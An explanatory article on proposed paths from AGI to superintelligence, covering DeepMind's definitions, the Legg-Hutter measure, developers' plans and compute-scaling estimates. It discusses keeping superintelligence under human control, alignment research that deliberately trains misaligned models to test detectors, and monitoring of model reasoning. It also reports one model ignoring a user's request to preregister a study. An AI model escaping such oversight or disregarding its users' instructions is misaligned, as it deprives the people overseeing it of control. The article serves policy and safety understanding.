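# Proposed paths from artificial general intelligence to superintelligence, and what they assume

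## What do "AGI", "superintelligence" and a "path" between them mean?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system about as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all tasks. Many of the largest AI organisations now aim to reach AGI within the next decade, and some of their researchers and executives have begun to describe how a human-level system might lead to a superintelligent one and what should be in place before that happens. In the best-known short proposal, from June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman suggested that developers first solve alignment and then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated.

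Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers, users or society intend. Those three groups can intend different things, so the word covers problems of very different difficulty. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of the model, OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model" and pointed to a better understanding of what users want, which is alignment with users. Altman's proposal needs some assurance that a system far more capable than the people overseeing it will still do what people intend, which is harder to achieve.

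### Google DeepMind's working definitions

The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, first posted in June 2026 and since revised) uses "AGI" to mean a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. By its definition, a superintelligence must outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. AlphaGo is superhuman at Go and AlphaFold at predicting protein structures, but neither qualifies because each works in a single domain.

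To make the bar for superintelligence concrete, the DeepMind researchers imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, roughly a whole research field, working on a single problem for ten years with the technology and textbooks of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably beat them, and would need perhaps a year or less.

The 2010 date closes a loophole. People become more capable as their tools improve, so a group with unlimited tools could win any contest by inventing superintelligence and asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a system superintelligent once adding a large group of humans to it no longer improves its results. They rejected this definition partly because it could lead people to conclude, wrongly, that humans would then be obsolete. Humans would still have to direct such a system towards anything they find worthwhile.

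These definitions leave a wide gap between AGI and superintelligence. A system that matched human experts across a broad set of tasks without beating them would be past AGI but short of superintelligence, and the DeepMind report has no name for it. The word "system" can also cover more than one running program, so a single superintelligence may consist of millions of copies working in parallel.

Researchers often measure the resources behind AI progress in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same result with a third of the computation, a company's existing chips can do the work of three times as many. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth rates: computing power per dollar (about 1.5 times), spending on hardware (2.5 times) and algorithmic efficiency (3 times). They round the product, 11.25, down to tenfold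 growth a year. Each factor is uncertain, and multiplying them compounds the errors. More importantly, a tenfold increase in effective compute does not mean a tenfold increase in intelligence. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether capabilities would grow exponentially along with effective compute or only linearly.

### A scale without thresholds

The definitions can stay this loose because they lean on an older piece of mathematics by two of the report's own authors. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, went through the informal definitions of intelligence that experts had offered and distilled them into an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Then they wrote that down as a formula:

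$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The agent $\pi$ is the system being measured. Each $\mu$ is an environment, such as a maze or a card game, that takes in the agent's actions, returns observations and rewards, and can be described by a computer program. $E$ is the set of all such environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with every extra bit, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts for about a thousandth as much. The agent's universal intelligence, $\Upsilon$, is the sum of the weighted rewards.

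Some weighting is unavoidable because nobody can take a plain average over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter justify their weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Their example is the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone continues it with 10, but a fourth-degree polynomial that fits the same four numbers gives 58. The correct answer on intelligence tests is 10, so the tests reward a preference for simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) discusses Legg and Hutter's measure at length and rejects its reliance on Occam's razor.

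The formula gives sensible results in simple cases. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue collects a lot of reward in one fairly complex environment and almost none elsewhere, so its score is very low. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that records what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, then mostly repeats the actions that brought the most reward. This learner plays terrible chess, but it ranks higher because it can pick up simple regularities in almost any environment.

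The score can only be approximated for a real system, because no program can compute $K$ in general. Genewein and colleagues say that their use of the formula is "not literal". They use it to picture a line that runs from agents acting at random up to AIXI, a theoretical agent (also incomputable) that gets the highest possible score by definition. The formula does not specify where on this line a system becomes human-level or superhuman. "AGI" and "superintelligence" are then names for two regions of the line, and the definitions need only a large gap between them.

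Although the measure is continuous, a real system could move a long way along it in one jump, so actual progress need not be gradual. An average over every computable world may also be a poor guide to how useful a system is in the actual one, a criticism that Genewein and colleagues raise themselves.

### Good's argument, Bostrom's forms and the limits

The idea of a step beyond human level is much older than the current industry. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. That is too strong, because better designers produce an explosion only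 if they improve at least as fast as further improvements get harder.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In his best-known line, Good calls it the last invention that people need ever make, and organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* ends the quotation there. The longer version in a book excerpt on Bookmate adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That condition is close to what people now call alignment, and the explosion argument gives no reason to expect that it will hold.

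In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing organisation. A quality superintelligence thinks better than humans, somewhat as humans think better than chimpanzees. DeepMind's contest sets a speed requirement (a tenth of the time) and makes the opponent a collective, but it does not specify which of these forms the machine should use to win. The distinction matters because engineers can increase software's speed and numbers comparatively easily, by moving a program to faster chips or copying it a million times with its memory intact, but they have no similarly straightforward way to improve the quality of its thinking.

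None of these forms would be all-powerful. Genewein and colleagues list limits that bind any intelligence whatever:

- Physics. No signal travels faster than light, and erasing information costs a minimum amount of energy.
- Real time. Where a simulation is not precise enough, as with living organisms or economies, someone has to run the experiment and wait.
- Matter. Building things takes time, energy and materials, and some arrangements of matter may be impossible to reach at all.
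- Ignorance. Measurements have finite precision and knowledge is incomplete, which caps both prediction and control.
- Computational complexity. Some problems need impractical amounts of computation however clever the solver is, although these are often worst-case results and approximate answers may do well in practice.
- Logic. Some questions have no computable answer.

The list of six limits rules out omnipotence, but the DeepMind researchers concede that it does not show whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or restore the pre-industrial climate. Of the six, the wait for experiments probably affects the paths from AGI most directly, because it applies to AI research too.

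### Has AGI already arrived?

Since GPT-6 Astra began to roll out on 3 September 2026, people have disagreed about whether AGI, the starting point of these paths, has already been reached. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." On 6 September Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Both men had a commercial interest in the answer. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither named a definition, test or threshold, and that no generally accepted empirical test exists.

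The most useful independent evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based games without instructions, in which the player must discover the controls and the goal by trial. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model on the same games, 62.7% and 99.9%, obtained with different harnesses, the software that connects the model to the game. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long conversations. With reasoning effort set to "low", the Standard score dropped to 17.5% while the Provider Adapter score stayed at 98.0%. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from what the model retains between moves, not from an inability to work out the games.

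ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra was very efficient with the Provider Adapter, using fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels in ARC Prize's games. The human baseline came from tests on about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize calls the model a step change but writes that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike the world, and ARC Prize expects a future AGI to solve them on the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

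Sceptics go further. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia: "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI, even though the models are astounding". Halperin had asked GPT-5.6, an earlier OpenAI model, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. One errand with an older model is little evidence about Astra. Halperin also argues, more systematically, that each extra percentage point of expected growth should add about a point to real interest rates, and that rates are far below what explosive growth would imply. This is decent evidence about what investors expect but weaker evidence about what a model can do, since a system could match the median person on most cognitive tasks and still take years to affect a national economy.

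Halperin's standard was also stricter than DeepMind's. He was judging by the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which the AI critic Gary Marcus and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage have turned into ten tasks. Success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. The consultancy Forrester objects, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The objection is fair for at least one of them, writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, because hardly any well-educated adult could do it.

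Much of the disagreement is about what counts as AGI. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, separates generality from level of ability, two dimensions that the term has come to merge. The first large language models, for example, were general but barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, judging by generality alone. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who championed AGI before companies took up the term, denies that it has arrived even now, because today's models need so much more text and computing power to learn than a truly intelligent system should.

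### Uneven abilities

The line between AGI and superintelligence is also blurred, because AI systems improve unevenly. Current models are already superhuman at many things and poor at others. By the time their weak skills reach the human median, their strong ones will be far above it, so Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks.

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, illustrates the current profile in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and judges that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" meets that definition. From a single prompt, the model worked out how to control a small keyboard that, as far as he could tell, had no public instructions, and wrote six games for it. Asked for original research, it found a neat natural experiment in company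 registration fees and produced a paper that Mollick rates above what he would expect from second-year doctoral students. The paper ran to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and cut nothing. It also never preregistered the study, though he had asked it to. These examples are one user's impressions, but the failures are informative because they came from poor judgement rather than from the difficulty of the work.

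The two parts of DeepMind's account can also give different results for a system with uneven abilities. The Legg-Hutter score is an average, so great strength in some environments can make up for weakness in others, but the requirement of superhuman performance on "virtually all" tasks doesn't allow this. A system could score much higher and have large effects on the world while a few persistent weaknesses kept it from counting as superintelligent. It might even surpass people at AI research before it matched them at everything else.

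### Routes and orderings

A "path" from AGI to superintelligence can mean either a technical route or an ordering of goals. A technical route is a claim about what causes AI to become more capable, whether that is more computing power, new methods, many cooperating copies, or AI that does AI research. Evidence can count against such a claim. An ordering is a proposal about what people should achieve first, as when Altman puts alignment before low cost and wide access. People can agree about either the route or the ordering while disagreeing about the other.

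"Solve alignment first" is a workable plan only if alignment can be solved before superintelligence arrives. The loose definitions matter in practice here because, if capability rises continuously and at different speeds for different skills, there is no agreed moment when superintelligence begins. Developers would have to choose some other sign that it is time to stop and check.

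## What paths have AI developers proposed, and in what order?

Most published plans for getting from AGI to superintelligence come from the companies that hope to build it. They tend to be essays by chief executives, and they tend to be vague about how to tell when one stage is finished and the next can begin. Sam Altman does present his stages as a numbered list.

### The Gentle Singularity

In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, a post on his personal blog, that "the takeoff has started". Takeoff usually means AI's climb from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The singularity is the point when technology changes too fast for people to foresee what comes next. Altman expects living through it to feel manageable, because people get used to each wonder before the next arrives. He bases the forecast on three feedback loops.

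In the research loop, people use today's AI tools to find new ideas and build better AI, which then supplies the next set of tools. Altman calls this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguishes it from an AI system that rewrites its own code without human involvement. His evidence is thin because it rests on scientists' reports that they are two or three times as productive as they were before AI. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and a scientist who reads and writes twice as fast still has to wait for the experiment. His larger claim is that progress would be much faster if AI could do a decade of research in a year, or a month, but he doesn't estimate how likely that is. By choosing the word "larval", he also predicts, without arguing for it, that AI assistance will mature into autonomous self-improvement rather than level off first.

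In the investment loop, AI systems create economic value, companies respond by building more data centres, and the data centres run stronger systems that create more value. This loop was clearly under way in 2025, although it depends on investors continuing to expect returns.

The robot loop, the least developed of the three, was still hypothetical. People would have to make the first million humanoid robots by conventional means. The robots could then mine and refine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to build more robots, chip plants and data centres. Altman thought that robots able to do real-world tasks "may" arrive in 2027. He expects the cost of intelligence to fall close to the cost of electricity as data-centre production becomes automatic, so his cost forecast depends on the robot loop.

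The two steps come near the end of the essay:

1. Solve the alignment problem, so that developers can "robustly guarantee" that AI systems learn and act towards what people collectively want over the long term.
2. Then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated with any person, company or country.

Altman sets a high bar for alignment. His example of misaligned AI is the social media feed, which serves users' short-term preferences very well by exploiting something in the brain that overrides their long-term ones. A system that does exactly what each user asks could fail his test in the same way. For the access step, he relies on society's ability to adapt. He writes that some things will go really wrong, but that people will learn quickly if they have a lot of freedom within broad bounds that society sets.

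Altman numbers the two steps, but they aren't fully separate. Developers can't align a system with what people collectively want until somebody has worked out what that is, and he raises that question only under the access step, where he calls for a conversation about how to define "collective alignment". His list also omits the step of building superintelligence, although the access step assumes that it exists. He thinks the takeoff has begun, so developers must be building superintelligence while researchers work on alignment, and he doesn't say what developers should do if they finish building it first.

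Altman writes that the best path forward "might be something like" the list he gives. He is firmer one sentence earlier, where he writes that people need to solve the safety issues, "technically and societally", and that it is then critically important to distribute access widely. He therefore seems less certain about the details of the plan than about its order.

A reply to the essay, Techdirt's *Why Centralized AI Is Not Our Inevitable Future*, faults Altman for leaving out how the technology will be distributed and who will control it. That's a fair criticism of the access step, which gives an outcome but no way to reach it. Four months earlier, Altman had suggested giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget", an idea he called strange-sounding, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman pledges more openness as OpenAI works toward AGI* (2025). The June essay contains nothing as concrete.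 It was also partly meant to reassure. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, a broadly sympathetic commentary, interprets it as a strategically timed response to public anxiety and to the job-loss warnings of Dario Amodei, chief executive of rival developer Anthropic.

### How OpenAI's order changed

In February 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* had described a more supervised path. It defined AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", a higher bar than the median person. OpenAI proposed to advance safety and capability together rather than finish safety work first. It called separating the two a false dichotomy, because its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, and asked only that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress increase. It would release successively stronger systems so that society could adapt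 while the stakes were low. Later, developers might need independent review before training a new system, and the most advanced might agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models.

OpenAI also argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the safest combination was for AGI to come soon and for the takeoff after it to be slow. If AGI came late, there would already be many chips on which developers could immediately run and improve it, so the takeoff might be abrupt. A slow takeoff would give people time to learn from experience how to make the systems safe. This argument treated early speed as a safety measure, which suited OpenAI's own aim of building AGI soon.

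*Governance of superintelligence*, published in May 2023 by three of OpenAI's founders, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed that the leading developers either join a single project backed by governments or agree to cap the yearly growth in frontier capability. An international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would inspect and audit any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would not need licences or audits. The founders called the technical problem of making a superintelligence safe "an open research question".

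Two months later, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) proposed a way to answer that question. The company usually trained models on human judgements of their output, which stops working once people can no longer judge the output. It therefore planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, run it on vast amounts of computing power and have it work on aligning superintelligence. AI systems would help people evaluate other AI systems, automated searches would look for bad behaviour and its internal causes, and researchers would deliberately train misaligned models to check that their tests caught them. The company gave the project four years and 20% of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders had left.

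The order in July 2023 was thus human-level AI, then alignment, then superintelligence. Altman's 2025 version is shorter and sounds stricter, but it omits the inspectors, audits and speed limit. OpenAI had meanwhile stopped thinking of AGI as one sudden breakthrough, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, and had come to regard its 2019 decision to withhold the language model GPT-2 as overcautious. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, disagreed, arguing that GPT-2's staged release already followed the gradual approach OpenAI now favoured. The change matters for any plan that relies on finishing one step before starting the next. If capability increases gradually and OpenAI releases each advance as it comes, the public gets access to strong systems long before anyone has finished aligning the strongest.

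In February 2026 Altman returned to the idea of new institutions. He told a summit in Delhi that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away and that the world might need something like the IAEA for AI, as Hindustan Times reported in *Couple of years away from superintelligence*. He also warned that centralising the technology in one company or country "could lead to ruin". In April OpenAI published the five principles of democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Warns Superintelligence Could Concentrate Power Without Decentralization* describes them as a replacement for the company's 2018 charter.

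The fullest plan, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), followed on 8 June. It listed three goals: an automated AI researcher, a faster-growing economy whose gains are widely shared, and a personal AGI for everyone on Earth. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thought that by March 2028 AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of the company's research together with its human staff. They wanted this partly because they believed people could not make enough progress on alignment without AI systems working alongside them. They also wanted an international organisation that could slow frontier development when safety work fell behind.

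This returns to the reasoning of 2023 and conflicts with a literal reading of "solve alignment first", because an AI that is a very capable researcher would have to exist before alignment was solved. A system that can do alignment research can probably also do the research that makes AI more capable, so the plan works only if OpenAI directs enough of that system's work to alignment, early enough.

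By the autumn OpenAI was proposing a brake. On 22 November Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For a text of $N$ tokens (words or pieces of words) it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Pachocki's case rests on his view that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that developers' other techniques mainly harness it. He wanted developers to commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until their ability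 to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. One candidate was a successor to the tools that now monitor a model's written reasoning.

The proposal is more definite than anything in the 2025 essay, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out that nobody has specified the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. A developer can also make a model more powerful without lowering its perplexity, by giving it better tools, more time to reason or thousands of cooperating copies. This is presumably why Pachocki wants other measurements as well.

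Eight days later, OpenAI went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. It reasoned that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. Developers would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman admitted that this was not a natural position for him.

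This is the largest change in the sequence. In 2025 alignment was the only condition for spreading superintelligence, and by the end of 2026 OpenAI considered it necessary but not sufficient. A strict limit might rule out superintelligence in Google DeepMind's sense, since a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of coordinated experts would be very hard for anyone to follow. OpenAI now writes that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. In 2023 its founders argued that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. The two positions are compatible, because a company can promise to stop itself while doubting that anyone can stop the others. But if that doubt is right, the promise would do little to keep superintelligence from being built.

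OpenAI's view of access has changed less. In its April principles, the company prefers a future in which people hold power in a decentralised way to one in which a handful of companies control superintelligence, as TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct* reports. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* qualifies this, arguing that a free society probably doesn't need the most radical decentralisation imaginable, only a balance in which no actor or small group can dominate the rest. This gives "not too concentrated" a rough meaning, but OpenAI still doesn't set a numerical threshold.

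### Other developers' plans

Other companies have different priorities. Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) avoids the term AGI and describes "powerful AI", a model smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields. It would run as millions of copies, each working perhaps ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. Amodei thought it could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer, and might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. Under his plan, a coalition of democracies would first secure a clear lead in powerful AI, partly by limiting its adversaries' access to chips. It would then offer the benefits to a growing circle of countries in return for their support. Amodei thus accepts a temporary concentration of powerful AI in a group of countries, whereas Altman wants superintelligence not to be too concentrated in any country. Anthropic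 was also writing about AI that helps to build its successors by June 2026, in *When AI builds itself*.

Meta's plan begins with giving individuals access to superintelligence. In *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025), its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta had seen glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves, slowly, and that superintelligence was in sight. He wanted people to use it for their own aims, through devices such as smart glasses. He contrasted this with a central system that would automate all valuable work and leave people living on a share of its output. Zuckerberg acknowledged new safety risks and said Meta would be careful about which models it released openly, but he didn't make solving alignment a condition of the plan.

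Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft AI, came close to rejecting superintelligence as a goal. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (November 2025) asks how anyone could contain, let alone align, a system designed to keep getting smarter than people. Suleyman proposes building narrower systems instead, with superhuman ability in fields such as medicine, limited autonomy and people firmly in charge. Like AlphaFold, a superhuman diagnostician would be too narrow to count as superintelligent. The plan avoids much of the alignment problem by giving up generality, but it can't prevent others from building general superintelligence.

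Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, whose founding statement of June 2024 named safe superintelligence as its only product. The company planned to raise capability as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and expected that having nothing to sell in the meantime would shield it from commercial pressure. This plan put safety first and gave the public no access until superintelligence was finished. Sutskever softened it in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying he now put more weight on releasing AI gradually because people find it hard to imagine a very powerful system until they see one. On this point he had moved back towards OpenAI's position of February 2023.

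Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, presented a roadmap at its cloud conference in September 2025 with three technical stages and no safety conditions between them. In the roadmap, AI first learns from human knowledge, then acts in the world by using tools, and finally improves itself until it surpasses people. For the last stage, it would need raw data from the physical world, not just human descriptions of it, and the ability to improve its own training. Wu treated AGI as a certainty and only the starting point. Alibaba would supply open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the cloud computing to run them.

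Google DeepMind's researchers wrote a map, not a plan. Genewein and colleagues describe four technical routes from AGI to superintelligence:

- Scaling: developers keep increasing computing power, model size and data.
- New paradigms: researchers replace or substantially change today's way of building and training AI.
- Collectives: many AGI agents divide up work and together achieve what no single agent could.
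- Recursive improvement: AI speeds up AI research, which produces AI that speeds it up more.

The DeepMind researchers expect progress on all four routes at once, with gains on one helping the others. Only scaling has a historical record that forecasters can fit a model to. The researchers don't recommend an order for safety, cost and access. They list a deliberate slowdown among the possible obstacles to progress, along with shortages of data and money, and note that economic and political pressure might override it. Safety is also part of what they call the evaluation problem, which is that nobody yet has a fast, general way to measure whether a superhuman system is improving and remains aligned. Without one, self-improvement might stall, so even developers who care only about capability would have some reason to work on the problem.

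| Proposer | Technical route | What must come first | Who gets access | Date stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, June 2025 | AI-assisted research, investment and robots | Alignment | Everyone, within broad bounds that society sets | None for superintelligence; useful robots perhaps in 2027 |
| OpenAI, June to November 2026 | An automated AI researcher | Safeguards before each threshold, and a limit relative to people | Everyone, through a personal AGI | AI doing a significant share of research by March 2028 |
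| Amodei (Anthropic), October 2024 | Millions of fast copies of a very capable model | A lead for a coalition of democracies | The coalition, then countries that join it | "Powerful AI" possibly in 2026 |
| Zuckerberg (Meta), July 2025 | AI that improves itself | No stated condition | Individuals, through personal devices | None; rest of the 2020s decisive |
| Suleyman (Microsoft AI), November 2025 | Superhuman systems in particular fields | Containment and human control | People with practical needs, such as patients | None for general superintelligence |
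| Sutskever (Safe Superintelligence), 2024 and 2025 | Research without interim products | Safety ahead of capability | At first nobody until the end; later, gradual release | 5 to 20 years, said in 2025 |
| Wu (Alibaba), September 2025 | Learning from people, then acting, then self-improvement | The previous technical stage | Users of open-weight models and cloud services | None |
| Genewein and colleagues (Google DeepMind), 2026 | Four routes in parallel | No recommendation | No recommendation | AGI perhaps within a decade; none for superintelligence |

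Most developers expect AI to take over part of the work of improving AI, but they disagree about whether alignment, a political lead or wide access should come first.

### What the two-step plan assumes

Altman's plan can fail at several points, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the next. It needs all of the following to hold:

1. Growth continues. At least one route has to carry AI well past human level, or there will be no superintelligence to make cheap. Growth can also be too fast for the plan, since a quicker research loop leaves less time for alignment.
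2. Developers can finish alignment first. They need a solution, a test that tells them they have one, and a way to reach it without first building AI that is already too dangerous to use. Alignment must also be enough to keep people in control, which OpenAI itself doubted by November 2026.
3. Costs fall. The price of running a superintelligence has to come within reach of ordinary people, even if the best systems need far more computation than today's.
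4. Wide access is safe and spreads power. These are separate claims. OpenAI's April principles concede that very capable models may make it easier to create a new pathogen, and that no AI lab can ensure a good future alone. A person who can use a superintelligence also doesn't control it if one company sets the price and can switch it off.
5. Rivals keep to the order. A developer that skips the alignment step may reach superintelligence before the developers that don't. Altman has described to employees a path on which one firm shuts out all the others, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, and a firm in that position would have little need to share.

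## Could more computing power and more copies of an AGI be enough?

Altman's plan requires taking AI past human level. The approach that needs the fewest new ideas is for developers to keep buying more chips, training larger models and running more copies of them. Genewein and colleagues treat scaling and collectives as separate routes, but both depend on growth in computing power, because running more copies also takes more of it.

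### Five and ten years of growth

Ten years of the tenfold growth that the DeepMind researchers estimate (1.5 times from hardware, 2.5 from spending and 3 from algorithms) would multiply effective compute by ten billion. For every copy of an AI system that runs today, developers could then run more copies than there are people alive. Small changes to the yearly rate alter the result enormously:

| Assumption | Growth a year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
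|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's rounded estimate | 10 times | 100,000 times | 10 billion times |
| The same estimate before rounding | 11.25 times | 180,000 times | 32 billion times |
| Algorithms improve 6 times a year instead of 3 | 22.5 times | 5.8 million times | 33 trillion times |
| Yearly spending stays flat | about 4 times | 1,000 times | 1 million times |
| Nobody adds any computing power | 3 times | 240 times | 59,000 times |

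If spending stayed flat, companies would still buy chips every year, and the same money would buy more computing each year. Better hardware and algorithms together would multiply effective computing power by 4.5 a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 4. Over ten years, that gives a millionfold increase, which is ten thousand times smaller than their main estimate but would still make today's AI very cheap to run.

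The algorithmic factor is the hardest to estimate. Researchers measure how much computation a newer method needs to match an older result, such as the 2012 score of the image-recognition network AlexNet. Genewein and colleagues use a figure of threefold growth from such studies, but they also cite a 2025 estimate of about sixfold by Ho and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the research institute Epoch AI. Ho's team statistically combined many benchmarks to compare models that had never been tested on the same one. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom the DeepMind report also cites, estimate that the number of AIs that developers could run might grow about 25-fold a year.

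A weakness of all these estimates is that they measure how quickly an existing ability comes to require fewer resources, and the best systems may not improve at the same pace.

### From computing power to ability

Researchers have found that a language model's error in predicting text falls as a power of the computing used to train it. These regularities go by the name of scaling laws, and the simplest form is

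$$E(C) = a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is the amount of computing, $E$ is the part of the error that more computing can still remove, and $a$ and $\alpha$ are constants that researchers fit to the data. The philosopher Toby Ord, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, said that halving the remaining error takes a million times as much compute. This corresponds to an exponent $\alpha$ of about 0.05. A millionfold increase takes six years when effective compute grows tenfold a year, and ten years when spending is flat. A single year of tenfold growth removes about 11% of the remaining error.

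Ord calls this "a pretty bad scaling relationship", and it is a poor return on investment. But people value an AI for the tasks it can do rather than for its prediction error. A slightly lower error may allow a model to finish a long proof that it would otherwise have lost track of, and the formula does not predict when such improvements will occur. Some abilities have seemed to appear suddenly as models grew, though later analyses found that at least some of the jumps resulted from how researchers had scored the tests.

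Developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Ord (2025), in *How well does RL scale?*, argued that this scales worse than ordinary training and that most of its benefit comes from teaching models to think for longer. Longer thinking costs money each time the model is used, whereas a developer pays for training once. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, which introduces Ord's essays, adds that the cost of AI agents' tasks may be rising even faster than their length. Ord concluded that extra computing would bring less progress than many people expected. Models improved quickly over the following year, but that doesn't refute him, since much of the improvement may have come from paying for longer thinking.

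*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* makes a good reply. High costs would limit how widely people use a model, but they might matter much less if a single $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that no $100 query can. The author did not know whether such spending thresholds exist.

A more general argument for computing power starts from the computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 observation that general methods which use more computing tend to beat methods built on human expertise. If learning is a search through possible explanations and planning is a search through possible futures, then more computing means more search, and so more intelligence. Genewein and colleagues accept this in theory but note that brute-force search fails in nearly every realistic problem. In chess, for example, a typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so a program that examined every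 continuation would need about 35 times the computing to look one move further ahead. If its computing power grew tenfold every year for ten years, it could look only six to seven moves further ahead.

Strong chess programs win because they skip unpromising moves and can evaluate a position without playing it out. Such shortcuts make search feasible, but they can also limit performance, because more computing power won't help a system find the right answer if a shortcut has ruled it out. The performance of today's models also levels off fairly soon when developers give them more time to reason. The DeepMind researchers therefore expect that a single system will need new ideas as well as more computing power to keep improving.

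### Money, electricity and data

The spending factor looks the least likely to last. Growth of 2.5 times a year for ten years multiplies spending by about 9,500. At that rate, yearly spending that starts above roughly $12 billion would end up exceeding today's world output, which is a little over $110 trillion a year, and AI companies already spend far more than $12 billion. Even five years of such growth would multiply spending almost a hundredfold. Reaching the ten-billion figure would therefore require AI to have already made the economy vastly larger.

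Genewein and colleagues leave open how much of this growth the returns from AI could pay for. They add that spending could rise more slowly if progress came mainly from better algorithms. Investors can cover the gap between spending and revenue for some years, but not while spending grows by a factor of thousands, so revenue eventually has to grow about as fast as spending.

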